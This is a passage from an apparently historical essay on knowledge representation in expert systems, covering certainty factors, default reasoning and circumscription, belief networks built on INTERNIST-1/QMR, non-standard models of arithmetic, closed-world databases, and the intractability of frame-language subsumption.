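This reading reveals two assumptions, the first about how common the infection is. If one patient in a hundred has it, the odds are 1 to 99 before the evidence and 5 to 99 after, a probability of about 5%. If half of all such patients have it, the same evidence raises the probability to 83%. So 0.8 measures how far the evidence should move a doctor's belief, not how strong the belief should end up. Ranking organisms by their certainty factors gives the right order only if the organisms are about equally common, or if the experts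 had already allowed for how common each one is.

The second assumption is that the findings are independent. Suppose the finding in the second rule always accompanies the finding in the first. The second finding then adds no information, so the answer should stay at 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.8. MYCIN's builders knew about this and advised rule writers to put closely related findings in a single rule. That avoids counting them twice, but a rule writer must then check each new rule against the old ones, which weakens the claim that each rule stands on its own.

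These flaws seem to have done little harm in practice. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, says that most such systems performed the same when experimenters changed the numbers by up to 30%. MYCIN's field probably made it less sensitive to such changes, since missing a serious infection is usually much worse than treating one that isn't there, and a small change in a certainty factor seldom alters which drugs are worth giving. R1 needed no certainty factors, because a computer order either includes a part or doesn't. So the crude handling of evidence was a fault, but it is unlikely to have kept MYCIN out of hospitals.

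### Exceptions and the qualification problem

Doyle drew a different lesson from the same experiments. He discusses an investment program with a rule that if clients are in the 50% income bracket and study market trends carefully, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that they should invest in high technology. Experts readily supplied the "if" and "then" parts of such rules but hesitated over the number, and the number they gave could vary with the day of the week or the previous question. Doyle suspected that the number often stood for exceptions the expert knew of but had not listed. He proposed leaving it out, writing the rule as what usually holds, and adding exceptions when test cases revealed them. He expected this to take no more work overall, since anyone improving a program that uses such numbers ends up looking for the same exceptions.

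McCarthy had run into exceptions when stating rules in logic. In *Circumscription* (1980), he describes a program that has to deduce that a rowboat will get someone across a river. The program needs a sentence stating when rowboats work. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A reader can always think of one more condition, such as that nobody has filled the boat with rocks. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. A sentence that leaves out a condition is false, but a sentence that included them all would never end, and the program would have to check every condition before using it.

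People avoid this by assuming that things are normal unless they learn otherwise. Around 1980 several logicians tried to make that assumption exact, and a small example shows how two of their methods work. Write ¬ for "not", and take two facts about rowboats:

1. The Lark is a rowboat: Rowboat(Lark)
2. A leaky rowboat cannot cross the river: ∀x (Rowboat(x) ∧ Leaky(x) → ¬Crosses(x))

These sentences don't entail that the Lark can cross, since they have models in which it leaks. Raymond Reiter's solution, in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980), was to add a new kind of rule called a default. Here the default lets the program conclude that a rowboat can cross unless what the program has established contradicts that. Nothing contradicts it for the Lark, so the program concludes that the Lark can cross and, by sentence 2, that it doesn't leak. If someone then adds that the Lark leaks, sentence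 2 entails that it can't cross, so the default no longer applies and the program withdraws both conclusions. Reiter called a complete set of conclusions reached in this way an extension.

McCarthy's method, circumscription, keeps ordinary sentences and changes which models count. In the form that he published in 1986, the author writes that every rowboat that is not abnormal can cross:

3. ∀x (Rowboat(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Crosses(x))

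The program then compares models that contain the same things and the same rowboats, and keeps only those with as few abnormal things as possible. If it hasn't been told of a leak, nothing is abnormal in the models it keeps, and the Lark can cross in all of them, so the program concludes that it can. Once someone adds that the Lark leaks, the Lark is abnormal in every model, and the program no longer draws that conclusion. Its conclusions about other rowboats don't change. Unlike entailment, circumscription requires a conclusion to be true only in the most normal models.

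*Missionaries and Cannibals*, the next part of McCarthy's 1980 paper, applies circumscription to a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who proposes walking upstream to a bridge has misunderstood the puzzle, although nothing in its wording rules out a bridge. Circumscription lets a program assume that the only relevant things are those whose existence follows from the puzzle.

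McCarthy said that such conclusions are conjectures. A program might act on them at once, or it might first look for facts that would change the plan. Defaults require computation to check for contradictions, and they also leave much of the work to the person writing the rules. The program does not have to prove that nothing is wrong with the boat, but someone still has to write down what would count as something wrong. If a user reports that the oars are broken and no sentence connects broken oars with crossing, the program will still conclude that the Lark can cross. Its rule allows for exceptions, but it fails in the same way MYCIN did with cholera.

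### When defaults conflict

Two reasonable defaults can lead to opposite conclusions. In the standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so one default implies that he was a pacifist and the other implies that he was not. Researchers call this case the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

In default logic, a program that applies the Quaker rule first concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule. If it applies the Republican rule first, it concludes the opposite. Both results are valid extensions, and the logic doesn't rank them. A designer can have the program use either one, which makes its answer arbitrary, or accept only what holds in every extension, which leaves the question open. Circumscription also leaves the question open if the designer marks abnormal Quakers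 and abnormal Republicans separately and gives neither priority. The program can then conclude only that Nixon is an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican.

In some conflicts one default is clearly better. If rowboats normally cross the river and leaky rowboats normally don't, the second default should apply to a leaky rowboat because it is more specific. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) formally defines this preference. It doesn't help with Nixon, because neither Quaker nor Republican is the more specific category. Someone writing the rules could add one for people who are both, but they would first have to notice the conflict and know the answer, and a large knowledge base can contain a great many such conflicts.

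Doyle tried to recover degrees of belief from the extensions. He gave each extension with *n* statements a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and measured the belief in a statement by its share of the total weight. The Nixon diamond has two extensions of the same size, so the belief that Nixon is a pacifist is one half. It would still be one half if a survey had found that nine in ten Quaker Republicans were pacifists, because the figure depends on how many rules someone wrote and how they interact, not on how often the rules hold. Doyle admitted that he had no complete way to include measured frequencies. This is a serious gap in medicine, where a doctor often needs to know whether an exception occurs in one in ten patients or one in ten thousand.

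### Concepts without definitions

Defaults deal with rules that have exceptions, but a deeper objection concerns the concepts in the rules. A logical sentence about all vehicles requires each thing to be either a vehicle or not a vehicle. On the traditional view, a definition settles which it is by listing conditions that all vehicles, and only vehicles, meet.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch gathered evidence against that view in the 1970s. In one experiment, reported in *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Carolyn Mervis chose 20 members of each of six categories, including vehicles, fruit and furniture, and asked students to list each item's attributes. Hardly any attributes applied to all 20 members of a category. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, but the five least typical shared only two. People also rated items that shared more attributes with the rest of their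 category as better examples of it. Rosch concluded that people organise such categories around prototypes, or clear central cases, and that membership becomes less clear the less an item resembles them. Philosophers of law call a related looseness in ordinary words "open texture".

The ratings alone don't prove that a concept lacks a definition. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though they agreed that a number is either odd or it isn't. So a concept can have both typical examples and an exact boundary. The attribute lists are better evidence, because people failed to produce a common definition, but people may also be poor at stating definitions they rely on.

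AI researchers had meanwhile taken up the idea of prototypes. A program could store a description of a typical elephant, with four legs, a trunk and grey skin, and cancel any property that a particular elephant lacked. This made exceptions easy to handle, but Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, objected that if a programmer can cancel every property, nothing follows for certain from the statement that Clyde is an elephant. The programmer could even enter a rock as an elephant by cancelling the trunk, the legs and the property of being alive. The paper's title comes from a riddle that describes an elephant as living in the trees, after which the teller admits to lying about that part.

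Brachman was mainly concerned with composite descriptions, whose meaning depends on their parts. Everyone who fits "a person with at least three children" must also fit "a person with at least two children", and a program can work this out from the words "at least three" and "at least two" without being given it as a separate fact. If "at least three" is only a default, someone who fits the first description might have one child, and the inference fails. Programs need some concepts that work like definitions in order to build new concepts from old ones. This doesn't contradict Rosch, since "at least three children" can have an exact meaning even if "vehicle" doesn't, but it means that a knowledge base should keep definitions separate from statements about what is typical.

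Hubert Dreyfus thought that neither definitions nor lists of typical features could solve the problem. In the new introduction to his *What Computers Can't Do* (1979), he used Rosch's work to argue that people recognise things by comparing them with concrete examples, not by checking features. In his view, kitchen chairs, deck chairs and dentists' chairs share no useful list of features, and they are chairs because of their place in human life, which includes how bodies bend, when people get tired, and what tables are for. Anyone who tried to write all this down would find that each fact relied on more background of the same kind. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart Dreyfus extended the argument to expertise. They held that beginners follow rules, while experts see what to do because a situation resembles others they have dealt with. When a knowledge engineer asks experts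 for their rules, the experts fall back on what they learned as beginners.

If that were true of all expertise, MYCIN should have done much worse than the specialists in the meningitis trial, and it didn't. But before the trial began, a doctor had examined each patient, decided what was worth recording and put it into standard terms. Dreyfus's argument is mostly about that earlier step, which the trial did not test. He was also arguing against rules and symbolic descriptions written by people, not against programs that learn from examples, which are closer to how he thought people recognise things.

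### Probability on a network

In the early 1980s Gregory Cooper and Judea Pearl developed what are now called belief networks, which gave researchers who favoured probability a reply to Szolovits and Pauker's objection about data. In these diagrams, each node stands for something uncertain, such as a disease or a finding, and arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each node needs probabilities only for the combinations of its direct causes. As Szolovits and Pauker explain, most things in a large field are not directly related to most others, so a small fraction of the possible arrows is enough. Fifteen years after their first paper, they accepted that it had become possible to build medical expert systems on a correct probabilistic model.

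The knowledge base of INTERNIST-1, later used in its successor Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was used to test the method on a large scale. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) turned it into a two-level network, with 40,740 arrows linking 534 diseases to 4,040 findings. They took the starting probability of each disease from national records of about 192,000 hospital patients discharged in 1984. For the arrows, they used INTERNIST's five-point scale of how often patients with a disease have a finding. One of the original developers estimated a probability for each point, such as 0.025 for 1, 0.50 for 3 and 0.985 for 5.

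Many findings have several possible causes. If ten diseases can cause a finding, a complete table would need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of diseases. Shwe and colleagues reduced this to ten by assuming that each disease produces the finding through its own mechanism, independently of the others. The finding is then absent only if every mechanism fails. If one disease produces it with probability 0.6 and another with 0.5, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so a patient with both diseases has the finding with probability 0.8. MYCIN used the same arithmetic to reason from two findings to a disease, while this calculation goes from two diseases to a finding. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing such probabilities, then gives the probabilities of the diseases from the finding.

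This difference in direction matters when more than one disease could explain a finding. Suppose that diseases A and B each affect 2% of patients, occur independently, and produce the same finding with probability 0.8, and that nothing else produces it. A patient with the finding has a 51% chance of having A. If a test then confirms B, the chance of A falls to 2.4%, because B already accounts for the finding. With MYCIN-style rules, confirming B would leave the support for A unchanged unless someone had written a rule for that case. A network also handles the Nixon diamond better. Its author has to supply the probability that someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican is a pacifist, and if nobody knows that figure, the author can see the gap while building the network.

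The network's knowledge base still lacked about 200 of the diseases that its developers wanted to include, so Shwe and colleagues gave each finding a "leak" probability, the chance that it occurs without any of the listed diseases. For a fast heartbeat this was 0.153, the highest in the network. Szolovits points out that if a program assumes its list of diseases is complete, it is bound to misdiagnose a patient with an unlisted disease. A leak probability lets the program leave a finding unexplained, but the program still cannot identify the missing disease.

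Even so, the network still treated each disease and each finding as either present or absent. Shwe and colleagues give cirrhosis of the liver as an example. In a patient known to have cirrhosis, slow blood clotting is a sign that the disease is severe, and so makes other signs of severe disease more likely. A network with only "cirrhosis" and "no cirrhosis" misses that connection. Adding a category for mild cirrhosis would help but would add another boundary. The probability in such a network expresses doubt about whether a patient has a disease, not the degree to which the patient has it. Fever is also a matter of degree. A doctor who reads 37.9 °C on the thermometer is sure of the temperature but unsure whether to call it a fever. In fuzzy logic, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1960s, it would count as a fever to some degree. A probabilistic program can avoid the question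 by using the temperature itself as evidence, but only if its builders have probabilities for different temperatures.

Shwe and colleagues listed other simplifications. They treated diseases as independent, although a narrowed heart valve makes heart failure much more likely. They also treated a patient's history as an effect of disease, as if a heart attack caused years of smoking. Because exact calculation on the whole network was impractical, they estimated the answers by random sampling. They chose to start with these assumptions, measure the results, and then correct the assumptions that mattered most. They first hoped to show that the new version would diagnose accurately compared with QMR. Its main advantages were that anyone could see the assumptions, and that a later version could combine the probabilities with costs and benefits to recommend tests and treatments.

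Some doctors doubted that better mathematics would help. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, quotes the physician Alvan Feinstein, who dismissed much of this work as "Bayesian and decision-analytic fantasies" that ignored how doctors make judgements. Pople, who had designed INTERNIST, thought this was uncomfortably close to the truth. Studies often found that diagnostic programs, whatever their method, did as well as experienced doctors in their own fields, but the programs had little effect on practice. He thought this was because most of them required the doctor to know in advance which set of diseases to choose between, and doctors mainly want help when they don't know that. Belief networks partly solve this problem, since the QMR network evaluates all 534 diseases together, but Pople was also thinking of how experts decide which findings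 belong to the same problem and which are misleading.

By the 1990s the proponents of probability were looking elsewhere for the main obstacle. Szolovits wrote in 1995 that changes in the handling of uncertainty were probably not the most important advances in medical computing. In 1993, he and Pauker had suggested that the greatest limitation was perhaps the lack of patient records that programs could read, and the difficulty of fitting advice into a doctor's working day. Hospitals had no common format for their data, so doctors had to type in each patient's details, usually with a different vocabulary for each program.

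## The case that axioms do not fix what they describe

The four sentences about Ann, Bob and Cara were also true of larger families and of the numbers 3, 2 and 1. Other axioms can also be true of things they weren't written to describe, and some logicians and AI researchers have argued that axioms alone can't determine what they are about. This argument applies mainly to logic-based AI, whose researchers expected axioms to contain most of a machine's knowledge, and it is not an established explanation of why expert systems declined. It starts from some results about arithmetic.

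### What it means to have only one model

Two models are isomorphic, or have the same structure, if their elements can be paired one to one so that all the names, relations and operations match. Pairing Ann with 3, Bob with 2 and Cara with 1 shows that the family of three is isomorphic to those numbers. The family with a second child, Dan, is not isomorphic to either, because it has one member too many. All models of a categorical theory are isomorphic to one another. Informally, as Väänänen (2020) puts it in *Tracing Internal Categoricity*, only one interpretation of the theory's symbols makes its axioms true.

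Categoricity therefore fixes only a structure and leaves open which objects have it. This is enough for mathematicians. In *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, Gaifman (2004) counts isomorphic models as the same interpretation and calls it a wild goose chase to try to find out what mathematical objects really are.

Even an expert can overlook an unintended model. Patrick Hayes, who wrote the 1969 paper on the problem of intelligence with McCarthy, did so in *2 ideas after our last meeting (2018.1.24)*, a mailing-list discussion that Alex Shkotin started in 2018. Hayes stated that 0 is a number, that every number has a successor different from itself, and that 0 is not a successor. He wrote that there must then be infinitely many numbers. But three numbers are enough to meet these conditions, if the successor of 0 is 1, the successor of 1 is 2, and the successor of 2 is 1. The usual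 axioms exclude this loop because they require different numbers to have different successors, and here 1 is the successor of both 0 and 2. Hayes was writing informally and certainly knew the usual axioms, but a program would have had only the conditions he typed.

### Numbers larger than every numeral

In first-order logic, adding further axioms cannot exclude all the unintended models of arithmetic. The standard axioms cover successors, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. First-order logic cannot express "every property" in a single sentence, so the axioms include a separate induction sentence for each property that a formula can express.

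The proof that unintended models exist uses the compactness theorem, which states that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite part of the set has one. The theorem holds because a set with no model would entail a contradiction, and by Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem that contradiction could be proved from the set. A proof has finitely many steps, so it would use only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences on their own would have no model.

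An unintended model of arithmetic then takes five steps:

1. Start with the axioms and add a new name, *c*.
2. Add the infinitely many sentences *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2, and so on.
3. Choose any finite part of this enlarged set. It contains a largest numeral, say 1,000. The ordinary numbers are a model of that part if *c* names 1,001.
4. By compactness, the whole set has a model. In that model, *c* names something larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other numeral.
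5. Remove the name *c*. The structure is still a model of the original axioms, but it is not isomorphic to the ordinary numbers. An isomorphism would have to pair 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on, which leaves no partner for the extra element.

The extra element behaves much like a number. It has a successor, and it is either even or odd, because the axioms entail that every number is. Adding more axioms doesn't remove it, because the same five steps work even if the axioms include every true first-order sentence of arithmetic.

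The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem is about the sizes of infinite models. A collection is countable if every element can be given a place in a list, which is possible for the whole numbers but not the real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), any first-order theory with a countably infinite model also has an uncountable one, and any countable first-order theory with an infinite model has a countable one. Models of different sizes can't be isomorphic, so no countable first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical.

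The first-order axioms for the real numbers therefore have a countable model, although the real numbers are uncountable. As Gaifman recounts, the logician Thoralf Skolem observed in 1922 that the axioms of set theory also have a countable model, if they have any. Yet those axioms entail that uncountable sets exist. The two facts are compatible because a set is uncountable within a model if the model contains no list of its members, even if such a list exists outside the model.

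### What second-order axioms cost

Second-order logic adds variables for properties, so induction becomes a single sentence about all of them:

∀X ([X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y + 1))] → ∀y X(y))

The second-order induction axiom excludes the extra element. Let X be the property of being reachable from 0 by adding 1 a finite number of times. Zero has it, and if a number has it, so does the next. By the axiom, everything in the model must then have it, but the extra element doesn't. Together with two axioms about successors, the induction axiom determines the natural numbers up to isomorphism, which makes the three axioms categorical. Practically all commonly occurring mathematical structures have categorical second-order axioms, according to Väänänen, and the first axiom systems for arithmetic and geometry, by Richard Dedekind, David Hilbert and others, were categorical.

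But second-order logic has no complete mechanical proof system. In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of anything that follows from the axioms. If the same were true of second-order logic, a program could list everything that follows from the second-order axioms of arithmetic. Because those axioms are categorical, each sentence of arithmetic is either true in all their models or false in all of them, so either the sentence or its denial would eventually appear on the list. The program could then answer any question in arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can do this.

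Logicians can recover a complete proof system by interpreting "every property" as Leon Henkin did, to mean every property in a limited collection that can differ between models. But the collection may leave out the property of being reachable from 0, and then the axioms again allow unintended numbers. A reasoning program therefore can't have both categorical axioms for an infinite structure and a proof method that finds every consequence.

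### From many models of the blocks to one

These theorems matter less for AI than they seem to, because they are about infinite models. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) points out that mathematicians use first-order logic to describe infinite collections, whereas AI researchers mostly use it for finite ones. Its main benefit in AI is that an author can leave things open, for example by recording that Bill has a male cousin without knowing who he is.

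Finite theories can also have unintended models, for the simpler reason that they leave facts unstated. Suppose a program that stacks blocks can use the words "on" and "on the table", and its only sentence is that A is on B. This is true if there are two blocks and A is on B. It is also true if there are fifty other blocks in the room, or even if "A" and "B" name the same block, since the program has no sentence that rules out a block being on itself.

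Raymond Reiter, who devised default logic, identified the assumptions that people make when they read a database, and these remove the extra models. Write ∨ for "or":

| Sentences in the knowledge base | What the new sentences exclude | Models left, counting isomorphic ones once |
|---|---|---|
| On(A, B) | | Infinitely many |
| Unique names: A ≠ B | One block with two names | Infinitely many |
| Domain closure: ∀x (x = A ∨ x = B) | Any other block | 32 |
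| Closed-world assumption: the denial of every plain statement that does not follow from the facts on record | Any relation not on record | 1 |

After the third step, five plain statements are still open: that A is on A, that B is on A, that B is on B, that A is on the table, and that B is on the table. Each could be true or false, so there are 2⁵ = 32 models. The closed-world assumption makes all five false, which makes the knowledge base categorical. But in its only model, block B rests on nothing, because nobody recorded what it is standing on. To avoid this, the author has to record that B is on the table before making the closed-world assumption.

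Users of ordinary databases rely on these assumptions all the time. Levesque and Brachman describe a university database that lists csc248 and csc373 as computer science courses. If someone asks how many computer science courses there are, the database returns two. The two facts alone don't entail this answer, because both codes might name the same course, and there might be other courses that aren't listed. The unique-names and closed-world assumptions rule out those possibilities, so the program can count the listed courses.

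A knowledge base with only one model can't represent incomplete knowledge. Suppose the author of the blocks knowledge base knows only that A is on B or on the table. Neither "A is on B" nor "A is on the table" follows from this, so the closed-world assumption adds the denials of both. The denials contradict the original sentence, so the knowledge base now has no model. A narrower assumption that still leaves a single model doesn't solve the problem, because in that model A is either on B or not. The knowledge base needs at least two models to leave the question open.

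Levesque and Brachman compare a knowledge base that has only one model to a map, because a mapmaker can't show a river passing through one of two distant towns without choosing which. They also give an example of a conclusion that can't be reached by counting. Suppose we know of two computer science courses, one of them csc373, and learn that csc148 or csc149 or both are also computer science courses. If csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number, csc149 can't be one, so csc148 must be, and there are three in all. A person can work this out, but a database can't even store the fact that at least one of csc148 and csc149 is a computer science course.

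Levesque called a knowledge base "vivid" if it represents its subject in this direct way. *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) defines one as a finite list of plain facts about named things, together with Reiter's three assumptions. A program can answer questions about it by looking things up. It finds out whether some block is on B by trying each name in turn, and whether A is *not* on the table by checking that "A is on the table" is missing from the list.

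A knowledge base can have only one model and still not be vivid. For example, suppose it contains the sentences "p or q", "not p, or q" and "not p, or not q". All three are true only if p is false and q is true, but a program has to reason through cases to find that out. Designers who wanted quick answers therefore sometimes replaced uncertain information with something more definite. If a program is told only that Serge works in Toronto or Montreal, a default could choose one of the cities. The program could then look up where Serge works, but it would have recorded a guess as a fact.

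### Hayes, McDermott and the limits of deduction

Hayes proposed in 1978 that researchers use first-order logic to formalise common-sense knowledge of the physical world on a large scale. His *Naive Physics Manifesto* treated unintended models as a test of the axioms. If a simple structure that is plainly not the physical world satisfies the axioms, they are too weak and their author should add more. Hayes expected a large theory with many connections between its concepts to rule out more of these structures than a small one. He also thought that perception and action could help fix what some symbols refer to. Even a categorical theory needs some link of this kind, because the final version of the blocks knowledge base is still true of two suitably related numbers. The person who enters the facts, or a camera and an arm, connects its symbols to blocks.

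In *A critique of pure reason* (1987), Drew McDermott writes that Hayes thought the theory of models would let researchers study many problems of representation without writing programs. McDermott, a Yale computer scientist (not the John McDermott who worked on R1), had been sympathetic to this approach. He now asked how anyone would know when they had written enough axioms. One possible test was whether obvious facts had short proofs. But this test works only if people usually reach obvious conclusions by deduction, and he had come to believe that they don't. In *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), McCarthy quotes McDermott's view that very few interesting inferences are deductions.

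One of McDermott's examples was a person who sees an empty soda cup and infers why it is empty. Someone may have drunk the soda, or spilled it, or never filled the cup. What the observer knows is consistent with each explanation, so it entails none of them. People still choose one, usually correctly. More axioms about cups would rule out some explanations, but the observer would often still have to decide which of the others is most likely.

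McCarthy answered a draft of the paper in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that the soda inference involves more than deduction, but thought deduction was an essential part of it. McDermott had also remarked that people don't prove their plans will work. McCarthy replied that they do something very like it within a simplified description of the situation, but also need other kinds of reasoning to convince themselves that the description fits the world well enough. This is a reasonable defence of logic, but in making it McCarthy concedes that deduction from the axioms doesn't show whether the axioms fit the world.

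McCarthy also criticised Hayes for basing all of everyday physics on pieces of space-time, which he thought made most common-sense reasoning needlessly cumbersome. He predicted that a good formalism would take years and probably "a touch of genius". But he saw no real alternative to logic, and he bet that anyone who devised a rival way to express general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic.

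Other researchers also replied to McDermott. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed that most reasoning is not deductive, but wanted to keep some of what was attractive about the logicists' method. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had understated the problems with logic. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, considered the analysis superficial and thought the underlying problem was inconsistency and conflict. Inconsistency is the opposite of having too many models, because a knowledge base that contradicts itself has none. By the definition of entailment, it therefore entails every sentence, including absurd ones.

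### When extra models do harm

Unintended models can't make a sound reasoner draw a false conclusion, as long as the real situation is one of the models. An extra model can only remove conclusions, and it removes none if exactly the same first-order sentences are true in it as in the intended model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* explains that Abraham Robinson built such a model of the real numbers, with infinitely small numbers in it. Proofs in calculus are often easier to visualise with these numbers, and any theorem in the original first-order language that holds in his model also holds for the real numbers. In 2001 Jacques Fleuriot used Robinson's method to mechanise some of the proofs in Newton's *Principia*.

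A knowledge base with several models is often a correct description of what someone knows. Moore (1982) argued that only systems based on logic and deduction had so far addressed the problem of incomplete knowledge. In a stock example, three blocks are in a row. The first is green, the third is red, and nobody knows the colour of the middle one. The question is whether a green block is next to one that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it is next to the red one. If it isn't, the first block is next to it. The answer is yes in every model, so the knowledge base entails it, even though it doesn't entail which pair of blocks meets the description. A program restricted to one model would first have to guess the middle block's colour, while checking all the cases takes computation but requires no guess.

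Extra models do cause trouble when they block a conclusion the author expected, as happened with the family sentences. Adding the missing axiom fixes this, so it is largely the problem of missing common sense again. Graves, an engineer who has described aircraft and molecules in formal languages, treats it as routine in the discussion that Shkotin started. He writes that engineers' axioms generally have more interpretations than intended, and that part of the job is to find the assumptions that exclude the wrong ones.

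Default reasoning produced a harder case, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1986. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The program has a rule that firing a loaded gun at someone kills him, and a default that things stay as they are. It should conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But the rules also allow a model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each model contains one exception to the default, since either Fred stops being alive or the gun stops being loaded. Circumscription keeps the models with the fewest exceptions, so it keeps both, and the program can't conclude that Fred dies.

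The conflict resembles the Nixon diamond, except that here everyone agrees on the answer. In his notes on McDermott's paper, McCarthy reported that his group had already found two formalisms that solved the problem by giving earlier events a suitable priority. He admitted that McDermott could probably find new difficulties, and that a really hard one might take years to solve. The example seriously weakened the hope that one simple principle of normality would be enough for common-sense reasoning, but it was a research problem rather than a fault in a product.

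Excluding too many models is more dangerous than excluding too few, because excluding too many can make the program give wrong answers instead of none. Domain closure is safe only if the author knows everything that could be relevant, and McCarthy thought this was rarely true in everyday physical reasoning. Domain closure was a safer assumption for R1's computer parts than for INTERNIST-1's list of diseases.

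The published trials of MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and R1 report no errors caused by an unintended model. None of these programs worked out what was true in every model of its knowledge base, so the problem could hardly have shown up in that form. Another deployed system may have failed for this reason, but its engineers would probably have called the fault a missing rule and added one.

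## The case that correct reasoning costs too much

Even if a knowledge base has all the axioms it needs, a program still has to work out what follows from them, and that can take impractically long. In the mid-1980s Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued that this was a basic limit on logic-based AI, because the more a language can express, the harder it is for a program to reason correctly in it. A designer can restrict the language, or accept that some questions may take almost forever to answer, but can't combine a rich language with a guarantee of quick and correct answers.

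### Why the worst case worried them

Levesque and Brachman thought of reasoning as a service inside a larger program. The larger program uses it to check whether a sentence follows from the knowledge base, and can't continue until it gets the answer. A mathematician with an unsolved problem may be happy to let a theorem prover run for months and redirect it if it seems stuck, but a robot can't wait that long to find out whether it is raining or where its umbrella is. If one minor question out of thousands takes years, the robot stops until a person steps in.

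They considered two obvious remedies. Engineers can build faster theorem provers, which helps but guarantees nothing. They can also set a time limit, after which the program answers "unknown". That is much better than a wrong answer, but nobody can then predict which conclusions the program will reach, because they depend on the details of the theorem prover as well as on the knowledge base. Changing the notation doesn't solve the problem. English can express everything that first-order logic can, so a program that drew every correct conclusion from English sentences would have the same difficulty.

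Levesque and Brachman preferred to restrict what an author can put in the knowledge base. They admitted that this is not a full solution, but it lets a designer specify exactly which conclusions the program will draw. Databases and Horn rules are restricted in this way. It is hard to know which restrictions are enough, and their main example shows how misleading a designer's intuition can be.

### A small language and one extra operator

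Many AI programs of the time stored their knowledge in frames, which describe a kind of thing by its more general kinds and its attributes. In 1984 Brachman and Levesque, in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, reduced such systems to a small language called FL, which has four operators:

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND person male) | Anyone who is both a person and male |
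| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | Anyone whose children are all doctors, including anyone without children |
| SOME | (SOME child) | Anyone with at least one child |
| RESTR | (RESTR child male) | The relation "male child", or son |

RESTR narrows a relation, so that (ALL (RESTR child male) lawyer) describes anyone whose sons are all lawyers. The language without RESTR is called FL⁻.

One description subsumes another if everything that fits the second must also fit the first, whatever the facts are. A program needs to test for subsumption in tasks such as placing a new description in a hierarchy of old ones. In FL⁻, a simple matching procedure is enough. For example, it can compare the general description (AND person (ALL child doctor)) with the specific one (AND person (SOME child) (ALL child doctor) (ALL child rich)).

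1. The program removes any nested ANDs and merges conditions on the same relation. The specific description becomes (AND person (SOME child) (ALL child (AND doctor rich))).
2. It takes each part of the general description and looks for a match in the specific one. The first part, "person", is there.
3. The second part, (ALL child doctor), needs an ALL condition on children. The program finds one and applies the same test to the descriptions inside, asking whether "doctor" subsumes (AND doctor rich). It does.
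4. Every part has a match, so the general description subsumes the specific one.

In the other direction the test fails, because nothing in the general description matches (SOME child). The number of steps grows with the square of the length, so two descriptions with a thousand parts each need roughly a million comparisons. Brachman and Levesque proved that the procedure never gives a wrong answer. They showed how to construct, whenever a part has no match, a situation in which something fits one description and not the other. In this example, a childless person fits the general description but not the specific one.

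With RESTR, matching part by part no longer works. In English, one of the paper's examples compares "a person whose children are all doctors" with "a person whose children are all rich, and a male whose rich children are all doctors with a specialty in surgery". The first description subsumes the second, because in the second all the children are rich and all the rich ones are doctors. But no single part of the second description requires every child to be a doctor, so the program has to combine two parts to detect this.

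A program could still combine parts quickly if it only had to follow one rule after another, as a Horn engine does. RESTR causes more trouble because it lets an author divide people into cases. Here is an invented description:

(AND (ALL (RESTR friend (SOME child)) happy) (ALL (RESTR friend (ALL child doctor)) happy))

The first half requires every friend with a child to be happy, and the second requires every friend whose children are all doctors to be happy. Together they imply that all the person's friends are happy, because the second half covers friends with no children, for whom "all their children are doctors" is trivially true. Neither half is enough alone, so the program has to check both cases, even though FL has no operator for "or" or "not".

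The proof that FL is intractable uses this kind of division into cases. In a simplified version, a description of a person lists many kinds of friends who must be happy, such as friends who have a child and a dog, and whose cars are all red. The program has to determine whether all the person's friends must then be happy. They need not be if a friend could fit none of the listed kinds, so the program looks for a combination of having or not having a child, a dog, a car and so on that avoids every kind on the list. Someone with a car avoids the condition about red cars if the car is blue. With *n* such relations there are 2ⁿ combinations. This search is the same as finding an assignment of true and false that satisfies a set of plain statements, which is NP-hard. A fast test for subsumption in FL would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

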